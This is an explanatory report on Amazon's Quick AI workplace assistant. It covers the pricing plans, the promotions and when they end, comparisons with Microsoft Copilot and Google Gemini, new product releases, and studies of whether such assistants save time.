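The plans cost the same at 6 hours and 40 minutes of use (3h = 20). Professional is cheaper beyond that. Above eight hours it stays $4 cheaper, because each further hour costs $3 on both plans.

Until 31 January 2027, a promotion includes three hours of agent time in Essentials, which makes it cheaper than Professional at any amount of agent time. For h hours, where h is at least three, Essentials costs 3 + 3(h − 3) = 3h − 6 dollars. At eight hours that is $18, compared with $20 for Professional. Above eight hours, Professional costs 3h − 4 dollars, so Essentials remains $2 cheaper.

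| Agent hours used | Essentials, standard | Essentials, until 31 January | Professional | Enterprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3 | $3 | $20 | $40 |
| 3 | $9 | $3 | $20 | $40 |
| 6 | $18 | $12 | $20 | $40 |
| 8 | $24 | $18 | $20 | $40 |
| 10 | $30 | $24 | $26 | $40 |
| 15 | $45 | $39 | $41 | $40 |
| 20 | $60 | $54 | $56 | $46 |

Under the standard allowances, Enterprise becomes the cheapest plan above about 14.7 hours, even for someone who never creates a dashboard.

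Storage can make Professional cheaper even for light users. If a company's staff average s GB each and stay within their agent hours, Essentials costs 3 + 5(s − 1) dollars per person, which reaches Professional's $20 at 4.4 GB. A company that indexes 500 GB for 100 people, or 5 GB each, would therefore pay less on Professional.

### Promotions with an end date

*How AWS Support Saved Me $530* describes what happened to Vivek V. after a promotion on an earlier version of Quick ended. AWS had waived the $250 fee until 31 January 2026, and Vivek V. forgot to cancel an administrator's subscription before then. AWS then charged more than $500, which included the fee and a package of dashboard sessions. At the time, a single user on a "Pro" subscription was enough to trigger the fee, even if nobody used the AI features. AWS refunded the money, although Vivek V. had only its free support plan.

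When the Essentials allowance drops from three hours to one in February, any limit profile that an administrator has already set will stay the same. In AWS's example, a five-hour limit allows a reader two paid hours beyond the promotional three, for at most $6. After the change, the same limit will allow four paid hours, or $12. For 500 readers, the maximum extra charge would double from $3,000 to $6,000 a month without anyone changing a setting.

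AWS is also waiving the $250 fee until 31 March 2027 for accounts that have only dashboard authors and readers. An account with 100 readers and no other users would go from $300 to $550 a month in April. Authors also lose their free upgrade to Enterprise features on 31 March. Companies that want only dashboards may want to ask AWS about its separate pricing for them before then.

### What a buyer can learn from a trial

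Seats, the account fee and storage are fairly easy to budget for. Agent hours are harder to predict because they depend on how long Quick takes to do a company's tasks, how quickly the company's other software responds, which modes people choose and how many scheduled jobs they create. AWS publishes no typical figures for any of these.

AWS offers new business customers 30 days of Enterprise for up to 25 people and waives the account fee. A customer can have those people do their normal work, then look up each person's hours in the administrator's console. Running the same report once in Fast and once in Smart would roughly show how their rates differ. The first month may be a poor guide to later use, since some people will experiment more than usual and others won't yet have set up any scheduled jobs.

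The average can also be misleading. Suppose nine of ten testers use half an hour each and the tenth uses 14.5 hours. Based on the average of 1.9 hours, you would expect each person on standard Essentials to use 0.9 extra hours, for a total of $27 in extra charges. But nine people would actually pay nothing extra, and the tenth would owe $40.50. Moving that one person to Professional would be cheaper.

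Customers with an AWS account move straight to paid Enterprise when the trial ends. If all 25 people are still on the account, the first monthly bill will be $1,250.

According to AWS's FAQ, individuals get a different trial, 30 days of Plus, when they sign up. They can use it to find out whether Plus is enough for them, but not to work out a cost per hour.

A trial can't yet show what Quick Docs, Sheets and Slides will cost. On 2 December, *AWS Quick Docs Preview Is Invite-Only* (Kowalski, 2026) reported that AWS's pricing page didn't mention any of them. AWS already charges agent hours when Quick generates a Word or Excel file, so it may do the same when an agent edits a Quick document.

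## How does Quick compare with the assistants of Microsoft and Google?

Microsoft and Google sell AI assistants alongside the email, calendar and document programs that much of the world's office work depends on. Microsoft 365 Copilot works inside Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook and Teams, and also has its own app. Google sells Gemini in Workspace, which helps people write and search inside Gmail, Docs, Sheets and Slides, and Gemini Enterprise, a separate subscription for searching a company's data and running agents. Gemini Enterprise is the closer match for Quick. Google announced it on the day Amazon launched Quick Suite in October 2025, according to GeekWire's *Amazon takes on Microsoft and Google in the workplace*.

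Microsoft and Google change their features and prices often, so the table gives dates where they matter.

| | Quick | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Google Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where people use it | Apps for Windows, Mac, iPhone and Android; browser; add-ins for Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Outlook | Inside Microsoft's office programs; Copilot app for computers and phones | Inside Gmail, Docs, Sheets and Slides; Gemini phone apps; Gemini Enterprise in a browser |
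| Prioritised list | Activity Feed, covering email, messages, calendar and business software | Outlook feature that marks important email | Gmail's AI Inbox, announced in January 2026 |
| Agents that run unattended | Scheduled agents in AWS's data centres | Agents built in Copilot Studio | Agents built in Workspace Studio or Gemini Enterprise |
| Other companies' software | Microsoft 365, Google Workspace, Slack, Salesforce and many more | Connectors to Salesforce, ServiceNow, Google Drive and others | Gemini Enterprise connects to Microsoft 365, Salesforce, SAP and others |
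| Price per user per month | $3 to $40 on business plans, plus $250 per account | About $30 in October 2025, plus a Microsoft 365 subscription | Gemini Enterprise $30 in October 2025; Gemini in Workspace comes with business plans |

All three companies offer some version of nearly everything in the table. Which product suits a customer depends largely on the software it already has. For example, a sales representative's company might use Outlook for email, Slack for chat and Salesforce for customer records.

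### One feed or a sorted inbox

The Activity Feed, which GeekWire calls Quick's signature feature, puts items from all three of the representative's programs in one list. Microsoft and Google began with email. In Outlook, Copilot can mark incoming messages that seem important and give a short reason for each. Gmail's AI Inbox, which Google first offered to a group of testers, picks out tasks and topics from the user's mail.

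If a colleague posts in Slack that the scanner the hospital ordered is out of stock, Quick can warn the representative, but a tool that sorts only Outlook can't. Either product could catch the same news in an email. The feed is therefore most useful to people who get a lot of urgent news outside their mailbox. It adds less at a company that uses Microsoft for email, chat and calendar, because employees there can ask Copilot what they missed across Outlook and Teams.

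Microsoft's feature has the advantage of showing why it promoted a message. If Copilot promotes a message because it came from the representative's manager, she can see that and decide whether she wants all of her manager's emails at the top. AWS does not say that Quick's feed gives a reason for each label, so a user who disagrees with a label has to guess what to change.

### Agents that run without the user

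Amazon was catching up with Microsoft and Google when it moved Quick's scheduled agents to the cloud in September 2026. A company's Outlook or Gmail messages are already on Microsoft's or Google's servers, so an agent that runs there doesn't need the user's laptop. In 2025, Microsoft's Copilot Studio could already start an agent at a set time or when an email arrived. In December 2025, Google released Workspace Studio, a similar tool for people who don't write code.

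Quick differs more from Microsoft's and Google's assistants when the laptop is on. It can read folders on the disk, operate a browser to reach an old system that has no connector, and hand programming work to a coding agent. Access to local folders would help an engineer with ten years of drawings on a local drive much more than a company that keeps all its files in OneDrive or Google Drive, where Microsoft's and Google's assistants can already read them.

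Use of unattended agents seems to be growing. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told investors in October that the number of automated tasks in Copilot had nearly doubled since July (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*). He did not say how many tasks there were, so the growth could have started from a small base.

The products also differ in who chooses the AI model. Nadella said 90% of Copilot queries used a new auto mode, which sends each task to whichever model offers the best mix of quality, speed and cost. Quick users make that choice themselves by picking Fast, Balanced or Smart mode. Auto mode spares people a decision that most of them have little basis for making, but a Quick user who knows that a contract needs careful reading can choose the slower setting.

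### Access to other companies' software

Amazon's main argument for Quick is that customers can keep the software they have. AWS tells them to add Quick "to the tools you already use" and lists extensions for three browsers, Slack, Teams and four of Microsoft's office programs, but none for Google's Docs, Sheets or Slides. Quick can connect to Google Workspace and read its contents, and its Chrome extension works in the browser where people edit Google documents. Even so, Quick is better equipped to edit a Word file than a Google one.

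Mission Cloud's *What's Next AWS* (2026) says Quick stands out for how aggressively it tries to work across rival products, such as Slack and Teams or Outlook and Gmail. It predicts that this will matter most to large companies with many different systems, and gives CDW's acquisition of Mission Cloud as an example. After a merger, half the staff may use Gmail and the other half Outlook, and combining the two can take years. An assistant that reads both could be useful in the meantime. Mission Cloud is an AWS partner, so it has an interest in Quick doing well.

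Google's and Microsoft's assistants can connect to other companies' software, so Amazon's description of its rivals' products as "walled gardens" was already out of date when Amazon used it in April 2026. Google had by then announced Gemini Enterprise, which it said connects to Microsoft 365, Salesforce and SAP. Microsoft offers Copilot connectors for Salesforce, ServiceNow, Jira and Google Drive, so the representative could ask Copilot about a customer's record in Salesforce as well as the emails in her mailbox.

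Copilot works best with Microsoft's own programs, where it can use a Teams meeting transcript or rewrite a paragraph in Word without anyone setting up a link. For other companies' software, someone usually has to configure a connector, as with Quick. Quick relies on connectors for almost everything, so Amazon has more reason to make them good. Buyers can learn little from a total such as "1,000 applications" about whether Quick can update the one Salesforce field their sales team needs. The best test is to list the five programs their staff use most and try the same tasks in each assistant.

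Amazon's claim that customers needn't migrate applies only to adopting Quick. Leaving an assistant can be harder, and Mission Cloud's author expects this to be true of Quick, Copilot, Gemini and Anthropic's Claude Cowork alike. A company that leaves Quick keeps its email in Outlook, but it would have to rebuild its agents elsewhere and would lose whatever Quick had learned about its staff.

### Comparing the prices

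When Quick Suite launched, PYMNTS's *AWS Debuts Quick Suite as a Secure, Lower-Cost Rival to Copilot* put Copilot and Gemini Enterprise at about $30 per user per month and Quick at $20. Quick Professional also had a $250 monthly account fee, so at those prices it was cheaper only for more than 25 users. Quick and Copilot each cost $750 a month for 25 users, while for 100 users Quick cost $2,250 and Copilot $3,000.

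Microsoft narrowed the gap in December 2025 by launching Copilot Business at $21 per user for companies with up to 300 seats. At that price, Quick Professional is cheaper only above 250 people, so most companies that qualify for Copilot Business would pay less for it than for Professional. Quick Plus, which has no account fee, can cost slightly less than Copilot Business but lacks the central controls of Quick's business plans.

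Copilot also requires a Microsoft 365 subscription, which makes it much more expensive for a company that uses Google Workspace. A company that already pays for Outlook and Word would keep that subscription with either assistant, so the requirement adds nothing to its costs.

Heavy use of Copilot Business can cost extra, as it can with Quick. Millward reports that Microsoft turned on usage-based billing by default for eligible services under the plan on 1 December 2026. The default limit is 4,000 Copilot Credits per user per month. At one cent per credit, Microsoft's pay-as-you-go rate when it introduced the unit in 2025, the limit would come to $40, nearly twice the price of the subscription. A company with 100 users could then pay up to $4,000 a month on top of the $2,100 for its seats. Companies can change the limit or set it to zero to turn off the extra billing.

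In Quick Professional, by contrast, extra hours are off until an administrator allows them. A small company without a full-time administrator may find that safer.

Google's bundling is harder for Amazon to compete with. In January 2025, Google added Gemini to its Workspace business plans and raised their prices, by $2 per user per month for the popular Business Standard plan. A company on one of those plans already pays for an assistant in Gmail and Docs, whether or not its staff use it. If 50 people there also want Quick Professional, the company would pay another $1,250 a month, and its finance department would have to decide whether what Quick does that Gemini doesn't is worth the extra money.

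Microsoft also bundles its assistant with other products. Its new E7 licence, which it announced in March 2026 at $99 per user per month, combines Copilot with security products, a system for managing agents and everything in the cheaper E5 licence. A company that buys E7 for the security products also gets Copilot, so Amazon has to sell it a second assistant.

### How many people use them

*Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results* (Redmond, 2026) reports 470 million paid Microsoft 365 seats. Few of them include Copilot. Microsoft counted 15 million paid Copilot seats in January 2026, which would be about 3% of the current total.

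Microsoft did not update that count in October, but it reported that Copilot's daily users had risen by nearly 50% in a quarter and more than fivefold in a year. Those figures are consistent with steady growth, since four quarters of 50% growth would multiply the number of users by about five. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, added that E7, which includes Copilot, had reached "millions" of paid seats. A paid seat shows that an employer bought a licence, but the employee may never open Copilot. The number of daily users would be a better measure, but Microsoft does not publish it.

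Google said in February 2026 that it had sold more than 8 million paid seats of Gemini Enterprise, four months after launching it. This figure leaves out people who use Gemini only through Workspace.

Amazon has named some of Quick's customers but has not published a user count. Thakkar lists 3M, Allianz, BMW Group, EchoStar, GoDaddy, Hyundai, Mondelez and New York Life, and Amazon added Southwest Airlines, LabCorp and the PGA Tour in its September announcements. These are large employers, but a company with 100,000 staff could be on the list even if only 200 of them had Quick. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Quick's share of this market is large or tiny.

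### The advantage of owning the mailbox

On the day Quick Suite launched, GeekWire observed that Amazon had no equivalent of Microsoft 365 or Google Workspace, so it had to persuade people to add its assistant to their existing tools, while Microsoft and Google could build theirs into their own suites. SoftwareReviews' *Amazon Quick Suite Unveils AI-Powered Productivity Tools for All Employees* made the same point about Copilot, which appears in programs that workers already open every day.

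This affects whether people use an assistant at all. When the representative is writing to the hospital in Outlook, Copilot is a button beside her draft. To use Quick's desktop app, she has to remember it, switch to it and bring the result back. Amazon's Outlook add-in gives her a Quick button too, but her company has to install it first. Small inconveniences like these can decide which of two similar tools people use regularly.

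Microsoft and Google also control Quick's access to Outlook and Gmail, which it reads using tokens that each company issues. Either company could limit how many messages an outside program may fetch, charge for access, or tighten its rules on what the program may store. Google already requires many outside apps that read Gmail to pass a security assessment. Microsoft could also add Outlook features that only Copilot can use, in which case Quick would still work but would gradually fall behind.

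Salesforce, which owns Slack, one of the programs Quick reads, has already imposed this kind of restriction. In May 2025, it changed the terms for Slack's programming interface to stop other companies' software from copying and storing messages in bulk. Firms that sold search across all of a company's applications could still look up messages one request at a time, but could no longer build a permanent index of them.

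Microsoft and Google have reasons not to block Quick. Many of their customers also rent servers from Amazon and would object if a product they paid for stopped working. A sudden block would also invite another case from regulators. In September 2025, the European Commission accepted commitments from Microsoft to sell its office suites without Teams at a lower price and make it easier for competing products to work with them. Microsoft and Google are more likely to slow Quick's access or charge more for it than to cut it off.

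Security can be a reason to choose either Quick or its competitors. According to PYMNTS, Quick Suite keeps company data inside the customer's AWS environment and gives companies more visibility than the assistants embedded in Microsoft 365 or Google Workspace. This could appeal to a company whose databases are already on AWS. But the representative's email is with Microsoft. When Quick reads it and saves information from it, Amazon also holds some of that information, and the IT department has another set of permissions to manage. A company that keeps nearly everything with Microsoft might reasonably consider that worse for security.

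Some companies will use more than one assistant. Russell Jukes, chief digital information officer at the IT services company DXC Technology, told Millward that employees there use whichever assistant belongs to the program they are in, so someone drafting an email might use Copilot. DXC also built an agent in Quick that advises its staff on using AI. Jukes said that "no one has quite nailed the AI interface situation" and argued that Amazon has an advantage because it also owns the underlying cloud services that store data and run models. Microsoft and Google own such services too, so this advantage mainly applies against smaller software companies.

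Using both is convenient but means paying twice. It also splits an employee's history, since Copilot has no record of what the representative told Quick. Large companies may accept this while they work out which assistant people prefer. In a Morgan Stanley survey that Millward cites, 60% of companies had added an AI model for coding while keeping the ones they already had. The bank takes this as a sign that customers haven't settled on their suppliers. But programmers switch tools more readily than most office workers, so the result may not apply to email and documents.

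### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has an audience that Amazon lacks, because many employees already use ChatGPT at home and need no training to use it at work. ChatGPT has apps for computers and phones and can connect to Gmail, Outlook, Slack and SharePoint. In September 2025, OpenAI released a preview of Pulse to subscribers to its $200-a-month Pro plan. Pulse prepares a personal briefing overnight and shows it on the user's phone in the morning, using past chats and, if the user allows it, email and calendar. In November 2025, OpenAI said it had sold more than 7 million ChatGPT seats to workplaces. ChatGPT has the same main weakness as Quick, because it reaches a company's email through connections that Microsoft and Google control.

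Anthropic is both a competitor and a partner of Amazon. Its Claude Cowork, previewed in January 2026, works through multi-step tasks using files in folders the user chooses, much as Quick's desktop app does. Anthropic has also released test versions of Claude Whiteboards, which resembles Word, and Claude Sheets, a spreadsheet. Claude Data, a finished product, overlaps with Microsoft's Power BI, as Millward reports, and with Quick's dashboards. Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and sells its models through Bedrock. If a company chooses Claude over Quick, Amazon may still earn money from that choice, but it won't if the company chooses Copilot running on Microsoft's servers.

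### What Amazon released in November 2026

Amazon responded to its rivals' advantage by putting Quick in more of the places where people already work. By 22 November it had released a new browser version. Quick had worked in a browser since 2025, but the new version includes much of the desktop app, such as the prioritised feed, the daily briefing and the same agents, skills and connectors, according to AiSeek. Agents that a user starts or schedules in the browser keep running after it closes. The dashboards and spaces did not change.

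The browser version helps people who can't install software on a work computer or who have an older Mac that the desktop app doesn't support. Only the desktop app can read folders on the computer without uploading them.

AWS also updated its add-ins for Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Outlook. AWS released the first finished versions on 17 August, according to its announcement *Amazon Quick Microsoft 365 extensions are now generally available* (2026). In Word, Quick can mark up a contract with proposed changes. In Excel, it can clean imported data, build pivot tables and draw charts. In PowerPoint, it can fill in a company's own slide templates, and in Outlook, it helps manage the inbox.

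The add-ins are the best support for Amazon's claim that nobody has to migrate. If the hospital's lawyers send the representative a Word contract, she can open it in Word, have Quick compare its delivery terms with those in Salesforce, and return it as a Word file. According to HKU SPACE's *Amazon Quick for Microsoft 365* (2026), the add-ins work in both the desktop and web versions of Microsoft's programs and need no extra Quick licence on the Plus, Professional or Enterprise plans. AWS lists them among the features that Plus adds to Free, so someone on the free plan would have to upgrade.

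Amazon also relies on Microsoft's cooperation for the add-ins. Companies install them through Microsoft's admin centre or add-in store, and the add-ins can change a document only in ways Microsoft allows. Copilot appears in the same programs with Microsoft's full support.

### Quick Docs, Sheets and Slides

On 30 November, Amazon announced its own office programs. CBS News' *Amazon introduces docs, sheets and slides tools* (2026) reported that a preview of Quick Docs was due in December and previews of Quick Sheets and Quick Slides in January 2027. By 4 December, Millward reported that the rollout of Quick Docs had begun. Two days earlier, Kowalski had described Quick Docs as open only to invited customers.

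In Quick Docs, a user can assign a comment to a colleague or to Quick. If it is assigned to Quick, the assistant drafts the change as a tracked edit, which a person can accept or reject. Quick also has its own cursor, so people can watch where it is working. The document records whether a person or an agent made each edit, according to *Amazon Takes On Microsoft Office With AI-Native Docs, Sheets and Slides* (Faisal, 2026). If a quote contains a wrong price, this record should make it easier to tell whether the representative or her agent put it there.

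Each person uses their own assistant in a shared file. In an example from Thakkar, a sales lead has an agent update a slide with feedback from a customer's email, while a colleague in finance has another agent add prices that the two sides agreed on in a chat. Neither person has to find the message and copy it over. This could save time, but it moves information from a private mailbox into a document that others can read. The sales lead should check that the edit includes only the feedback and not, for example, a remark the customer made about a competitor.

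Quick Sheets will support pivot tables and more than 500 spreadsheet functions, so most ordinary formulas should work. It uses an in-memory engine that stores data by column, the same general design Amazon gave QuickSight in 2015. It can also draw on live databases, whereas a conventional spreadsheet is often out of date by the time someone emails it.

Thakkar argues that existing office programs are decades old and that AI "bolted on" to them never reaches its full potential. The argument has some merit, because an agent that can read a file's history and see every comment has more context than one that receives a pasted paragraph. But Google Docs has let several people edit the same file in the cloud since 2006, and Microsoft and Google can change their own programs to suit agents. Amazon's add-ins for Word and Excel are also bolted on by Thakkar's standard.

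The new programs also fit poorly with Amazon's promise that customers can keep their existing tools. Matt Garman, AWS's chief executive, said at re:Invent that Amazon built them because customers increasingly want to stay in Quick instead of switching between applications. That may be true of people who already spend the day in Quick, but for others, moving documents into Quick Docs is the kind of change Amazon has said they don't need to make.

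The investment bank William Blair expects adoption to be slow because Microsoft and Google are entrenched, according to Millward. Part of the reason is that companies exchange documents. The representative could write a proposal in Quick Docs, but the hospital will probably want a Word file or a PDF, and its lawyers will send back their changes in Word. A meeting plan that stays inside the company would be a better document to start with.

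Price could help Quick compete. Faisal reports that Quick Docs, Sheets and Slides will come with existing Quick subscriptions at no extra charge, although agents' work in them may still count towards agent hours. But a company could save a substantial amount only by cancelling Microsoft 365 or Google Workspace, and it would then need to replace its email and calendar, which the three Quick programs don't include.

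### Quick on HP computers

Amazon and HP plan to offer Quick in 2027 on some of HP's AI PCs, which have a chip designed to run AI models efficiently. The plan includes what Amazon calls hybrid inference, in which the computer does some of the AI work itself and sends the rest to the cloud.

A small model on the computer might handle simple jobs, such as summarising a short email, while a larger model in the cloud handles long contracts. Amazon says this would use tokens, the units of text that AI models process, more efficiently. It could lower Amazon's costs and might make short answers faster. Whether customers would pay less depends on how AWS counts agent hours for work done on their own computers.

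The agreement could also put Quick in front of people who would never have looked for it, just as Microsoft has long reached customers through new PCs. But HP's business PCs mostly run Windows, and Microsoft builds Copilot into Windows, so Quick would still have to compete with Copilot on those computers.

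## Is there evidence that Quick saves work?

Customers and Amazon staff say Quick saves them time, and some give large figures, but these are their own estimates. The best evidence about this kind of assistant comes from a randomised experiment with Microsoft 365 Copilot. People who received Copilot spent less time on email and about the same time in meetings.

### The September testimonials

AWS published statements from three customers when the desktop app became generally available. Justin Bundick, a vice president at Southwest Airlines, said employees get answers in seconds instead of waiting for someone to prepare a report, and that Quick "cuts time-to-insight significantly". He did not say how long a report used to take, or how many of the airline's 70,000 employees use Quick. AWS put his statement directly below its description of the Activity Feed, but he was talking about asking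 Quick questions about company data.

Chuck Metturdharma, chief AI officer at the medical testing company LabCorp, evaluated Quick before the release. Metturdharma said it was easy to adopt and that people can turn a concept into a working prototype "in a fraction of the time".

The PGA TOUR's statement was the most specific. Randall Kato, its vice president of golf technology, said staff who know golf but don't write software had built prototypes in days instead of weeks. They can then give the engineers tested requirements rather than a rough idea. Kato did not say whether turning a prototype into a finished system had also become faster.

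None of the three gave a measured comparison or mentioned spending less time on email. Their statements give some evidence that Quick helps people get answers and try out ideas, but less evidence that the feed makes a morning's messages easier to deal with.

### Figures from customers and Amazon's staff

Other customers and some Amazon teams have given numbers. These come from Amazon's launch post for Quick Suite in October 2025, AWS's current page of customer stories, and AWS's *Learn from Amazon*, a collection of examples from inside the company:

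| Organisation | Task | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Propulse Lab, marketing software | Customer service tickets | 80% less handling time |
| Kitsa, clinical trial software | Assessing possible trial sites | Days instead of months, at 91% lower cost |
| Jabil, manufacturing | Collecting payments and handling requests for quotes | Expected saving of about $400,000 a year |
| Genpact, business services | Manufacturing collections | Nearly 100,000 hours saved a year |
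| Amazon's Last Mile Delivery team | Research on new legislation | 30 minutes instead of two weeks |
| Amazon's supply chain team in Mexico | Manual work | Minutes instead of 15 to 20 hours a week |

Jabil's $400,000 saving is a forecast. At current prices, that amount would pay for about 830 Enterprise subscriptions for a year, so the saving would be substantial if only the collections and quotes staff needed Quick, but modest if Jabil bought it for everyone.

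Genpact's figure is hard to judge without knowing how many people do the work. If 1,000 people share the saving, each gains 100 hours a year, or about two hours a week. If only 100 people share it, each gains 1,000 hours, more than half of a normal working year.

The legislation example compares two weeks of work by several people with the 30 minutes Quick took to write its analysis. The 30 minutes does not include the time someone still had to spend reading the analysis and checking its references, which Amazon did not report.

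Amazon also chose which customers to feature, and a launch post is unlikely to include a company where Quick made no difference. Even an accurate before-and-after figure can overstate the software's effect. A company that automates its collections will often correct its customer records and drop unnecessary steps first, and those changes would save time without any AI.

News coverage can also present individual customers' results as general claims. TechRepublic's *Amazon Reports Strong Q3 Amid AI and Cloud Expansion* described Quick Suite in 2025 as "boasting 80% time and 90% cost savings on complex work". Those figures are close to Propulse Lab's 80% and Kitsa's 91%. If the figures came from these customers, each describes one company's experience with one task.

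Amazon's figures for its own use of Quick are vaguer. It said in October 2025 that tens of thousands of employees had tested Quick. In June 2026, AWS executives still cited tens of thousands of internal users, according to Constellation Research. These figures are too imprecise to show whether use had tripled or had not grown at all.

### The 115,000 employees at DXC

The largest deployment with a published figure is at DXC Technology, which announced on 10 February that it had finished deploying Quick to its 115,000 employees in 70 countries (DXC, 2026). Amazon carried the announcement on its own press site, and in it an AWS director, Jose Kunnackal John, repeats both numbers.

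That is the number of people who have access. DXC also said that more than 40,000 engineers, about 35% of the workforce, use its AI adviser agent. It did not say how often, so the total might include engineers who tried it only once.

Most of these employees did not have the desktop app either. DXC finished its rollout more than two months before the preview began. In DXC's *Co-innovating enterprise AI* (2026), an interview published a week before the general release, Kunnackal said the company had the desktop app "deployed across thousands of users".

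In the same interview, Jukes, DXC's digital chief, acknowledged that it is hard to get value from such tools. Jukes had rolled out DXC's first AI product like any other software, found that this didn't work, and said the industry had spent enormous sums without getting the returns it wanted. Kunnackal added that "logging in is not a measure of success". Jukes did credit two agents, one for staffing requests and one for routing sales leads, with saving teams hours of manual work, but gave no totals.

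By December, Jukes was describing a looser standard, telling Millward that DXC expects employees to progress from simple use to sustained sessions and that "it doesn't matter what you measure" as long as the bar keeps rising. The choice of measure does matter for deciding whether Quick saves work, because an employee who spends an hour correcting a bad report also has a sustained session.

DXC also has a commercial interest in the answer. It announced a consulting business that helps other companies adopt Quick on the same day as the deployment.

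### Independent accounts

A Constellation Research analyst who had used Quick since launch wrote in June that it was useful for daily and weekly workflows. The analyst liked that it recognised patterns and remembered earlier sessions. The analyst would use Quick if an employer provided it, but was undecided about paying for it on top of services from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, or in place of one of them.

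This is a favourable account from someone with months of experience, and the doubt about paying is informative. For someone whose time is worth $40 an hour, a $20 monthly subscription pays for itself if it saves half an hour a month. For an analyst who already has three assistants, Quick would have to save half an hour a month more than those do.

Business customers rate Quick highly on Gartner Peer Insights, a site where people review the software they use at work. By August 2026, Gartner's *Amazon Quick* page showed an average of 4.4 out of 5 from 166 ratings, with none below three stars. An engineer at a manufacturer gave it three stars, praising the technology but complaining that it was complex to set up and hard to learn. Another complaint was that usage-based pricing made costs hard to predict.

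It is less clear which product these people were rating. A reviewer at a large financial company gave "Amazon QuickSight" four stars but described a chatbot that answers questions from company documents, which sounds more like Q Business. Neither product had the Activity Feed.

App store ratings add little evidence. In January, the Australian App Store page showed no average because the rating had recently been reset. By June, the iPhone app had 24 ratings averaging 4.18, according to AppGoblin's statistics page, *Amazon Quick*. Another two ratings of one star each would have lowered the average to 3.9. All of these ratings date from before the feed reached phones.

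### The Copilot experiment

The closest evidence from a controlled comparison is on Copilot, Microsoft's main competitor to Quick. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) followed 7,137 workers at 66 large companies between September 2023 and October 2024. Each company recruited suitable employees and gave Copilot to a random half of them for six months. Random assignment matters because enthusiasts would otherwise sign up first, and they may already work differently from their colleagues.

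The researchers did not ask people how much time they thought they had saved. They used activity records from Outlook, Teams and Word, including several months from before the experiment. The main results were:

| Outcome | Average before | Effect of receiving Copilot | Effect of using it regularly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on email per week | 11.7 hours | 1.3 hours less | 3.6 hours less |
| Time in blocks of at least 30 minutes without email, per week | 26.2 hours | 1.4 hours more | 4.0 hours more |
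| Email outside working hours, per week | 2.2 hours | 0.3 hours less | 0.8 hours less |
| Email conversations answered per week | 13.6 | No clear change | No clear change |
| Time in Teams meetings per week | 5.2 hours | No clear change | No clear change |
| Time to finish a document with several authors | 288 hours | 42 hours less | 73 hours less |
| Documents completed per week | 0.76 | No clear change | No clear change |

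The time to finish a document runs from its creation to its completion, including nights and weekends, so 73 hours is about three calendar days, not 73 hours of work.

Regular users are people who used Copilot in at least half the weeks after it arrived. To estimate the effect on them, the researchers scaled up the average effect on everyone who received a licence. Their two email figures imply that receiving a licence turned about 36 in every 100 people into regular users. If 100 people together save 129 hours a week, and those 36 account for all of it, each of the 36 saves about 3.6 hours a week.

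This calculation assumes that the occasional users saved nothing. Someone who opened Copilot every third week may well have saved a little, in which case 3.6 hours is too high for the regular users. A company deciding whether to buy licences for everyone should use the 1.3-hour figure, which includes people who ignore the product.

The typical worker with a licence used Copilot in 39% of weeks, and one in ten never used it. Average use ranged from 6% of weeks at one company to 75% at another, and a person's employer predicted their use better than their previous work habits did. The same software could therefore produce very different results elsewhere than in a large deployment such as DXC's.

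### Twelve minutes or 77

*Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), an earlier analysis of the same experiment, found a much smaller saving on email. It used data from 56 companies and counted only the time people spent reading messages. People given Copilot spent 12 minutes less a week on this, and those who used it saved about half an hour. The later paper reported a saving of 1.3 hours (77 minutes).

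Most of the gap probably comes from what the researchers counted. The later paper measured email sessions, which end when the person goes 15 minutes without opening another message. Someone who opens an email every ten minutes while writing a report would count as doing email the whole time. If Copilot encourages that person to check the inbox twice a day instead, the measured time falls by far more than the time spent reading email.

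Fewer interruptions are valuable, but they aren't the same as fewer hours of work. A manager who cut staffing by 9% because of the 3.6-hour figure would probably be disappointed.

The result for documents also became weaker. In the earlier analysis, Copilot users finished their Word documents 12% faster. In the later one, with more companies, the improvement across all documents was about 5% and too uncertain to distinguish from no effect. The improvement was clear only for documents with several authors.

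Neither analysis can show whether people did their work better, because the researchers could not see the content of any email or document. In the earlier analysis, workers with Copilot opened about nine fewer messages a week but replied to roughly as many conversations as before, which suggests that they were skipping messages that needed no answer. However, if one of those nine had been an urgent request from a customer, the number of replies would have barely changed.

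Microsoft ran the experiment, and three of the later paper's four authors work there. Random assignment limits how much that could affect the results, and the paper does report no change in meetings, where people used Copilot most.

### Other studies of AI at work

The UK government's trials show how much the results depend on how time savings are measured. In June 2025, the Government Digital Service reported that 20,000 civil servants who tried Copilot for three months estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day, or more than two hours a week. The time they believed they had saved may differ from the time they actually saved.

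The Department for Business and Trade ran its own trial with 1,000 Copilot licences and did not find evidence that saving time had made its staff more productive. In observed set tasks, people with Copilot wrote emails faster and better than those without it, but analysed data in Excel more slowly and less accurately. An employer could therefore get a good or bad result for the same product depending on which tasks it tested.

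Gains in output are easier to measure in jobs where people do many similar tasks. Dillon and colleagues cite a study in which customer support staff with an AI assistant resolved 14% more issues per hour, and another in which programmers completed 26% more tasks. A sales representative's output is harder to measure. She might save an hour on email and use it to visit a customer, attend another meeting or go home on time. Danish researchers cited in Dillon and colleagues' later paper found that AI chatbots had no measurable effect on workers' earnings or hours, even though many people used them.

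### Why Quick's results could be different

The Copilot experiment ended almost two years before Quick's September release, and language models have become much better since then. Today's assistants should write better summaries and make fewer mistakes, so the experiment's results could understate what Quick can do.

Copilot also had the advantage of being built into Outlook. Quick's feed covers more programs and could save more time, but only for people who get into the habit of opening it.

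The feed also makes time savings harder to measure. If the representative answers ten messages from the feed instead of from Outlook, she spends less time in Outlook even if the replies take just as long. A study that measured only time in Outlook would wrongly count that as time saved.

The biggest difference is that AWS now promotes agents that work after the user closes the computer. Copilot in 2023 mainly responded to prompts, so a person was there to see each answer. An agent could save the representative an hour by preparing a report overnight, or take up her afternoon if it sends a customer the wrong price. The Copilot experiment included nothing comparable to either case.

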